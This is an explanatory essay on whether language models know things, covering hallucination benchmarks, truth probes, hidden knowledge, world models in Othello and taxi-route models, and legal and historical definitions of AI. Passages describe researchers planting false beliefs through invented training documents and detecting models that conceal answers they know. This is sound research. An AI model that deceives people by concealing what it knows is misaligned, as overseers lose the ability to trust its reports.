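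Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers on the newer version, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, 54 against 46, because it gave far fewer wrong ones. Which model knows more depends on how we define knowledge. If knowledge is just true belief, and we count every right answer as a belief, Fable knows more. A reliabilist may say Carbon knows more, because its answers are much more likely to be right. Someone who needs an answer for a legal case would probably prefer Carbon, while someone looking for ideas to check might prefer Fable.

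Fable's wrong answers don't prove that it misjudged its own knowledge, though. Under Kalai and colleagues' formula, subtracting one point for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 per cent. To maximize its score, a perfectly calibrated model would therefore answer whenever it was more than 50 per cent sure, and would get many of those answers wrong.

Newer models do not always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by four points. But two months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 per cent. Developers seem to have a good deal of control over how readily a model answers, so a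 change in the hallucination rate may reflect their choices more than what the model knows.

Models make more errors in longer conversations than on short factual questions, even when they can search the web. In HalluHard, a test from February 2026, another model asks two follow-up questions after each of 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without web search and about 30 per cent with it. These percentages are shares of all cases, so they cannot be compared with AA-Omniscience's hallucination rates.

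On the research questions, web search reduced the rate at which Claude cited sources that don't exist from 39 to 7 per cent. But in 30 per cent of cases Claude still gave details that the cited source did not support, down from 84 per cent without search. Unsupported details matter for justified true belief because, even if such a detail is true, the cited source gives no reason to believe it.

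## Measurements inside the models

A model may have information that never appears in its answers, and it may give right answers for reasons that have little to do with the facts. Many researchers therefore also examine its internal states. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every number a model computes, change any of them and run the model again.

The usual tool is a probe. To build one that detects truth, a researcher runs a model on a large set of statements, some true and some false, and records the internal state at one layer after the last word of each. In a typical model this state is a list of several thousand numbers. She then trains a classifier to tell the lists from true statements apart from the lists from false ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the statement true if the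 total is above a threshold. Finally, she tests the probe on new statements. The probe never receives the text, so if it labels them correctly, the numbers must contain information that correlates with truth.

Probes that seem to detect truth may be detecting something else. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of them negated. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, describes an earlier test in which the two philosophers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, roughly chance, even after some extra training on other negated sentences. Perhaps the probes had learned to detect words that usually go together.

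Even a probe that detected truth would show only that the information was present in the model. A botanist can read past droughts from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't use its rings as a record. To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to change its internal state and check that the output changes as expected, as it did when they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude and got "Sacramento".

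### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four standards, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that what researchers decode from the model's internal state is mostly true, on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. This is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, so they can't test it with a statement like "humans have free will". On settled questions, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

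Coherence means that the state is logically consistent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should also mark a paraphrase as true and the negation as false. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, would also be roughly coherent.

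Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way for cities as for numbers or plants. A probe trained on one subject would then work on others, including ones where researchers don't know the answers. There is some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern marking truth could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

Uniformity seems the least essential of the four. The brain may store beliefs about cities and beliefs about plants in quite different ways, and nobody would conclude that people lack one or the other. Herrmann and Levinstein more or less concede this. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and accept that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though it would lack a single state that researchers could conveniently read.

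The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief when it works out what to output. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and see whether it now recommends the newspaper. Use of a belief is harder to test than use of a grammatical feature. If researchers change a noun from plural to singular inside a model, the next verb should change from "are" to "is", but a belief has no single proper effect, because a model can use a true belief either to inform people or to deceive them.

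The four standards do not include justification, so a state that met them all would be a belief, and usually a true one, but might still not count as knowledge in the philosophers' stronger sense.

### Knowledge that models don't express

If a model's answers understate what it has learned, there should be questions on which its internal states do better than its words. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a way to compare the two on one scale. They treat knowing the answer to a question as ranking right answers above wrong ones. For each question they collect several correct and incorrect answers, give each a score, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one:

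K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answers are "Paris" (which scores 0.9), "the city of Paris" (0.4), "Lyon" (0.6), "Marseille" (0.2) and "Nice" (0.1). Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. "Paris" scores higher than all three wrong answers. "The city of Paris" scores higher than "Marseille" and "Nice" but lower than "Lyon". The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83, which is below the 1 required for full knowledge.

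Gekhman and colleagues measured expressed knowledge with three scores: the probability that the model would produce the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it would output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They measured internal knowledge with scores from a linear probe they had trained on other questions. They say that the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher K than all three of the other scores.

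The researchers tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about who married whom, who made a product, which label released a record and who wrote a book. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. The probe scored higher for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to a K of 0.70 against one of 0.50, and ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

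For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct one by hand. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe then ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. (On a stricter count, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent, the figure was 7.2 per cent.)

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers, so it correctly ordered all eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of producing them ordered only three pairs correctly. A random ranking of these six answers would be perfect one time in fifteen,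 so this single case proves little and the totals are better evidence.

Gekhman and colleagues compare such cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Someone in that state usually recognises the word when she hears it, but when Gemma was asked whether each answer was correct, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of 0.98. Only the probe, which the researchers had built, separated them. By Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth standard, information that makes no difference to what the model does is not a belief, so it can't be knowledge on any definition that requires belief. "Knows" seems a much better description of a model that picks out the right answer when asked but rarely produces it unprompted. The study also found many such cases, since asking for a verdict of "True" always gave a higher K than the other outward scores.

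Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, suspect that much supposedly hidden knowledge is hardly hidden. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. To see whether it had still picked up the difference, they measured how often a valid conclusion scored higher than an invalid one, a measure much like K. The result was 96 per cent using a probe's scores and 89 per cent using the model's own probabilities, where guessing would give 50. The model always favoured "yes" over "no", but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid.

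Counting an answer as "yes" only above a certain margin was alone enough to raise accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, with no access to the internal states. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe outperformed the output probabilities by less than one percentage point.

A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, though, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if they all shift by the same amount. A second finding by Villuri and colleagues casts more doubt on the result. When models wrote out conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as a probe did, and sometimes better. A probe can therefore seem to detect a model's knowledge when it is only detecting visible features of the text. The answers in *Inside-Out* were short names, which make such cues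 less likely but don't rule them out. *LUMOS* (2026) also criticizes studies of this kind for rarely checking what the model saw in training. Without that check, it is hard to tell a remembered fact from a good guess based on, say, the nationality of a surname.

The case for hidden knowledge is stronger when researchers already know that the model has the knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the police technique of showing a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. Dingeto gave eight models questions with candidate answers and used their internal states to identify which candidate they recognised. The method found the correct answer 70 to 87 per cent of the time when the models knew it and 28 to 40 per cent when they didn't; guessing would find it 25 per cent of the time. The rate stayed high when a model concealed an answer it knew,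 but when researchers had removed the knowledge by further training, it fell to the rate for answers the model had never known.

### False facts planted on purpose

Researchers can also study belief by giving a model a new one. If they invent a false fact, they know exactly where the model got it and can watch how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* to measure what they call belief depth. A planted belief is deep if the model applies it in tasks that are only indirectly related, still holds it after scrutiny and argument, and represents it internally in a similar way to facts it learned in the ordinary way.

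The researchers planted 24 false facts, most of them in Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted them by plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Some were false versions of earlier events. Others were false technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

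The researchers tried three ways of planting each fact. They put it in the prompt with a persuasive text, they edited the parameters directly, or they trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that took the fact for granted. (They mixed in as many ordinary web pages, so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact everywhere.)

Direct editing worked badly throughout. A fact in the prompt affected what the model did, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. Only training on documents produced beliefs that usually lasted. One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and it used the higher figure in related tasks that didn't mention the false fact. The researchers' tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most such beliefs also survived an instruction to answer from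 first principles and a debate in which a second model pointed out contradictions. In tests on another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

The beliefs that failed were mainly the absurd ones. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. If a physics student did both, we would hesitate to say which law she believed.

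A standard truth probe classified most of the planted facts as true, whether they came from documents or from the prompt. Yet the model readily abandoned the ones in the prompt. So when a probe classifies a statement as true, the model may only be treating it as true for the moment, and the probe alone can't establish that the model has a lasting belief.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on a smaller model. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts and searched for any linear pattern that separated the false from the true. One pattern identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers warn that a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and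 the pattern may reflect that.

These measurements bear on whether a model believes something, but hardly at all on whether the belief is justified. A model that comes to believe whatever 40,000 documents take for granted is only as reliable as those documents. Someone raised on bad textbooks has the same problem, but she can at least test what they taught her about baking by making a cake.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, revisited the method that had produced only shallow beliefs. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked section of the prompt before each document. They then put new false facts in that section and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, this "belief rate" was 9 per cent for the original model,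 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

Like Slocum and colleagues, they tested how firmly the model held its new beliefs. It abandoned them more often when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact did. They also used a method that translates a model's internal states into the words those states make it more likely to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words appeared when it processed a false fact from the prompt. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for a false fact than for true ones.

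This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the model wasn't silently rejecting the fact. The training also somewhat reduced the signal for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so the method may have become worse at detecting disbelief in general.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the source, to stop it from citing the prompt. The belief rate rose further, but the training made the rate weaker evidence of belief, since the model might have learned only not to mention the source. They acknowledge this, and say they use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. Any behavioural test for belief has this problem once developers train models to pass it.

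### Boards and street maps

Knowing a subject usually involves more than holding separate facts about it. A taxi driver who knows Manhattan can work out a route she has never driven because she has something like a map in her head. Whether language models have internal models of this kind is contested. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks models that generate text one token at a time cannot have them.

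The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and turn over the opposing discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. It received each game only as a list of squares, with no rules and no picture of a board. Its top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games doesn't explain this result, because when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it, a model trained on the rest made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

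The researchers then trained probes to read from the internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. More complex probes had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, against about 26 per cent on the untrained network. If the complex probes had been computing the board themselves from traces of the moves, they should have done well on the untrained network too.

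*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model records whether a square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. When the researchers trained linear probes to detect these categories instead of colors, the probes could read the board. A failed probe may mean only that it was trained to detect the wrong categories, so we should be cautious about concluding from one that a model lacks knowledge.

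Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used its board. They altered the internal states to change one square from white to black, which changes the legal moves, and the model's predictions changed to match. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler, later version in which pushing the internal state in one direction was enough. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery of the board to finding that something calling out legal moves in your game has been keeping a grid of seeds that exactly matches the state of the game. In this comparison, the intervention is like moving one seed and hearing a different call.

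The seeds represent something that can be true or false, such as that there is a black disc on a certain square. In this respect they are better candidates for belief than Claude's internal state for Texas. They are also accurate, and the model uses them, but they concern a single game, which is all the model can play.

Other experiments seemed to show that a model can predict well without an internal model of its subject. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of turns. The most accurate model chose legal turns 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map was a tangle, and the model performed much worse when forced to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the true map.

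Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its internal states identified almost all of the 4,516 intersections, and the model kept track of where the taxi was. When they changed the taxi's recorded position to one next to the destination, the model usually took the turn that led there. They also found a separate "compass" that pointed towards the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

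The mistakes had another cause. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a fairly small set of numbers. On long, unfamiliar journeys, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens and the noise grows, so the pattern for a different intersection can become the strongest. The model may then make a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the noise, most of the mistakes became much less likely.

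So the model was like a driver with a good map who sometimes loses her place. (The map was not perfect. In one test of whether the model linked each intersection to the next, the correct one came first for 77 per cent of streets.) This clearly illustrates the distinction between competence and performance that Grzankowski and colleagues used to defend chatbots against the argument from strange mistakes. It also shows that their defence is convincing only if we can find the competence and explain how it fails.

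Other failures may turn out differently. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) cites another study by Vafa and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on the paths of planets failed to recover Newton's mechanics. That result shows a limit to what those models knew, but not that they knew nothing, since astronomers could predict the positions of planets for many centuries before Newton.

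Small models trained on one game or one city are also weak evidence about chatbots, but they do count against the claim that predicting the next token can never produce an internal model of anything. LeCun may mean something more demanding, such as a model of the physical world that a system can use to try out actions before taking them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that language models given a new structure in the prompt may represent it internally and still struggle to use it. Leading models that write out their reasoning could sometimes use it, but imperfectly.

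### Reading whole thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks researchers most need to read a network's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot outside. Each consists of a proposition, which can be true or false, and an attitude towards it. If researchers find only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, they can't tell whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If they find the whole proposition that a country is at war, they still need to know whether the model believes it, wants it or is only supposing it.

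Chalmers sets researchers the goal of building a "thought logger", which would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Nobody had built anything close to this when he wrote.

Probes have come closest to measuring belief, and Chalmers counts the Othello board as an example. But a researcher normally has to train a separate probe for each proposition, so she can find only what she thought to look for. Training the probe also requires knowing which propositions are true, which is easy for a board game but much harder for politics or economics. And probes have mostly been aimed at belief, while on theories such as Stalnaker's, one can't determine what a system believes without knowing what it wants.

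Sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal state down into a small number of active features, can find things that nobody specified in advance. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found millions of features in a Claude model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified that feature, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. But most such features are concepts, which aren't true or false by themselves. Researchers would also need to see how the model combines concepts into a proposition, such as that the bridge is large. Feng and colleagues made a start on this with a probe that could identify which country each person in a short text lived in.

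The steps a reasoning model writes out are already propositions in English, and sometimes include goals and probabilities. But they can be inaccurate about what the model did, and they probably leave out a great deal.

Chalmers calls attitudes that persist even during sleep, such as lasting knowledge, dispositional. In a network they would be in the parameters, but probes read the internal states that arise when the model is running. Some researchers have tried to find and edit facts in the parameters. Meng and colleagues changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But the change worked in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome could make the connection either way.

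Sceptics may object that a machine has no attitudes to log. Chalmers responds by using "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind and which even a thermostat has. This lets researchers proceed, but even a perfect thought logger would not settle the dispute about real belief, just as Paul's instrumental belief did not. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that arguments about which one should be called belief are partly verbal.

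For knowledge, the most useful extension he proposes is probably "reason logging", which would record why a system holds each attitude. That could show whether an explanation the model gives is its real reason, which tests of what models say leave in doubt. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, took a small step in this direction by training probes to tell whether a model took a name from its own memory or from a passage in the prompt. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the probes scored up to 0.96, while classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.66. When a model drew on the wrong source, its error rate rose by up to 70 per cent. But even answers from the right source were sometimes wrong, because a model can misread a passage or remember a falsehood.

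## How computing, law and writers on superintelligence define AI

In August 1955 four researchers planned to ask the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a summer of work on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) used the new name for both an aim and a collection of methods.

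The 1955 Dartmouth proposal aimed at a machine with human abilities. It conjectured that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The proposed machines would use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The proposal also listed research topics such as networks of artificial neurons, rules for manipulating words, a theory of how much work a calculation takes, and the controlled use of randomness. A researcher could work on any of these without trying to build a machine that matched people.

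The plans for the summer were fairly modest. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM wanted to write a program that showed originality on a limited class of problems. John McCarthy wanted to design a formal language, with some of the flexibility of English, for programming a machine to learn to play games well. Marvin Minsky described a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions in that model before acting. Yann LeCun thinks today's language models lack something close to this.

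A mailing list at the end of the typescript defines the artificial intelligence problem as making a machine behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The list seems to date from after the summer, since it includes people who took part. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes the same formula to McCarthy and a similar one to Minsky, about doing things that would require intelligence if people did them. Neither formula specifies how many such things a machine must do. A pocket calculator arguably satisfies Minsky's version, since a person needs intelligence to multiply long numbers. A machine that could do everything people can would also satisfy it.

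### From textbooks to product labels

Some early researchers clearly used "AI" to mean the aim. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence*, quote Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". He can't have meant the methods, because researchers already had many of them.

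Textbooks gradually moved away from that aim. The Open University quotes three of their definitions. Bellman wrote in 1978 of automating activities we associate with human thinking, such as making decisions. Winston defined AI in 1992 as the study of computations that make it possible to perceive, reason and act. Dean and colleagues wanted programs that behave as an intelligent human or animal would. The best-known modern textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, treats AI as the study of agents that perceive their surroundings and act well, given their objectives. This sense of "agent" covers much more than language models with tools, and even a thermostat fits it. The definition also drops the comparison with people, so a program can count as good AI without resembling a person.

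According to Erler and Müller, the original AI programme ran into trouble between about 1975 and 1995, a period people in the field call the AI winter. For a while, the name "AI" had a bad reputation, and many researchers carried on under other names, such as pattern recognition and data mining.

The older approach produced expert systems, which are programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of TurboTax, which asks a series of questions and does the work of a tax accountant. Expert systems can fail badly in situations their rules don't cover, while machine learning systems tend to get worse more gradually. Hawley traces machine learning mainly to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and says that McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence"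 to distinguish his project from that field. If so, many of the methods that companies now sell as AI come from a tradition that McCarthy meant the name to exclude, although the Dartmouth list also included neural networks.

The label has also spread to much older techniques. Scientists have fitted curves to data for centuries, and many machine learning courses now use this as their first exercise. Since people usually count machine learning as part of AI, a company can describe ordinary statistics as AI. Hawley notes that some researchers chose the term, sometimes reluctantly, because "artificial intelligence" excites the public most and "statistics" least.

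People tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes familiar. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, points out that textbooks define AI indirectly, by the problems that seemed difficult but solvable at the time of writing. Those problems change as programs improve. In the 1970s most experts thought competent chess was too difficult for computers to manage any time soon, but a phone can now play like a grandmaster. Hawley quotes a folk definition of AI as a computer doing what we used to think only a human could do. Under that definition, a program can stop being AI even if its code stays the same.

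### Ultraintelligence, AGI and superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many writers date it to 1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine could design even better machines and that there would be an "intelligence explosion". He thought humanity's survival depended on building the first one early, but many people who now use his argument fear that such a machine could end humanity.

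Good's definition is stronger than his argument requires. A machine that surpassed people only at designing AI could start the same process, even if it were bad at diplomacy. The argument also doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. If each step were much harder than the last, progress could slow down instead of accelerating.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came later. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace it in nearly any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed, but the term caught on after Shane Legg suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel a few years later as a book title. Eden explains that specialists wanted a new term because "artificial intelligence" had changed so much in meaning that it no longer identified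 the point at which machines would rival people across a wide range of abilities.

In 2014 Nick Bostrom tentatively defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". His definition is slightly weaker than Good's "all", and it doesn't require a machine, so a biologically enhanced person could qualify. Bostrom also allowed for superintelligence in a single domain. Erler and Müller's examples are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program that mastered chess, Go and shogi. In that narrow sense, superintelligence has existed for nearly thirty years, but people who want to ban it presumably mean the broader kind.

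### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to define intelligence mathematically. Their informal idea was that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula, which Emmert-Streib and colleagues reproduce, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, much as a video game shows a new screen and awards points. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

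K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so simpler environments count more. The result, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose, unrealistically, that there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second would score about 0.1005. Another that earned 0.5 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second would score about 0.0635, because the second environment has so little weight.

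Nobody can compute the exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, including any that are still running and might yet produce the right environment. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The length of any program that works is an upper limit on K, so researchers can approximate the score, but in general they can't tell how close they are.

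The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the programs, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Eden adds that nobody had yet tested the measure empirically and that it had done little to clarify what AI means in practice.

But the formula does make one part of the larger aim, generality, precise. An unbeatable chess program gets rewards only in chess and similar environments, which are a tiny part of the total, so it scores very low. The formula has no term for belief, understanding or consciousness, and no score at which an agent becomes an AGI.

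### Strong and weak, general and narrow

Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in his 1980 paper on the Chinese room. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. Emmert-Streib and colleagues quote a later version, in which weak AI is the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI is the hypothesis that machines that do so are really thinking.

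"Narrow" and "general" describe how many kinds of task a system can do. Writers often use them interchangeably with "weak" and "strong". Hawley uses "weak AI" and "narrow AI" as alternatives, and Emmert-Streib and colleagues describe AGI as a new name for strong AI. In *The Language Labyrinth* (2021), an article that criticises loose use of human terms for machines, Rehak includes consciousness and intentions in AGI. He adds that questions about consciousness don't arise for narrow systems.

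They have arisen, though. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a thermostat, which is about as narrow as a machine can be, and Searle ridiculed him for it. Searle also imagined a room with a wide range of ability, since it can discuss anything in Chinese, but he denied that it understands the language.

Merging the pairs makes it easy to draw a conclusion about one from evidence about the other. Suppose a system could do every office job but had no experiences. If AGI must be conscious by definition, this system isn't AGI, and someone might conclude that the economic effects people expect from AGI are still far off. Someone else who sees a chatbot handle law, medicine and poetry may conclude that it must have a mind. Both inferences assume that general ability requires a mind, which philosophers dispute.

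### Definitions in law

Legislators need a definition of AI to settle what a rule covers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words, but also requires that the system be designed to operate with some degree of autonomy. The system may continue to adapt after its release, but does not have to.

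Neither definition mentions human abilities. The EU relies on the word "infers" to exclude ordinary software that only follows rules written by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret the word broadly, to include the techniques developers use to build the system, whether machine learning or methods based on logic and encoded knowledge. A spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam" therefore counts as AI, as do language models and early expert systems for medical diagnosis.

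The guidelines exclude standard spreadsheets from the definition. They also exclude a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's, even if it is technically machine learning, because its performance is too basic. They give a chess program that uses minimax as an example of an excluded classical method. It looks ahead through the possible moves, assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula.

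The chess example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, which list search among the logic-based techniques of AI. Minimax is a search method that AI textbooks have taught for decades. The European Commission says it excludes such programs because they need no prior learning from data and may adapt less well than systems that learn. But it includes expert systems, which don't learn from data either. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

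The definition is broad, but the Act imposes no obligations on the vast majority of AI systems. Its strictest rules apply to particular uses and risks. The Act has a separate category for general-purpose AI models, which must display significant generality and perform a wide range of tasks competently, though not necessarily as well as people do.

The main American definition, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), comes from a law that Congress passed in January 2021. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. It omits "content", the most obvious output of a chatbot, although one can treat each token as a prediction. It also requires people to define the objectives, whereas the OECD's "implicit" objectives can arise from the training data.

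Under the same statute, AI systems "perceive" environments, turn these perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. McDermott's warning about wishful names applies here. A court could find that a spam filter perceives a virtual environment under the statute, but that would not be evidence that the filter is aware of its emails or knows anything about them.

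An earlier American law contains both of the Dartmouth meanings. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces the law's definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers several things. One is an artificial system "designed to think or act like a human", and another is "a set of techniques, including machine learning", for approximating a cognitive task. An official who reported that a department used AI could mean either of these and be correct under the law.

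President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, adopted the 2021 definition but added a much narrower category for dangerous models. A "dual-use foundation model" needed at least tens of billions of parameters, and it had to work in many contexts and perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control by deception. This category is much closer to what people have in mind when they worry about AI, and it doesn't depend on whether the model is an AGI.

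### Levels and scores of AGI

Recent definitions of AGI have to specify how many abilities a system needs and whose abilities it must match. Google DeepMind's scale, which Morris and colleagues proposed, specifies both. It has no single threshold for AGI, and its labels for general systems run from "emerging AGI" through "competent AGI" to artificial superintelligence. Two people who both call a chatbot "AGI" on this scale may therefore disagree greatly about how good it is.

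(Even specialists can lose track of the two dimensions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as competent narrow AI and not as any level of AGI, but they rated ChatGPT in 2023 as general and emerging.)

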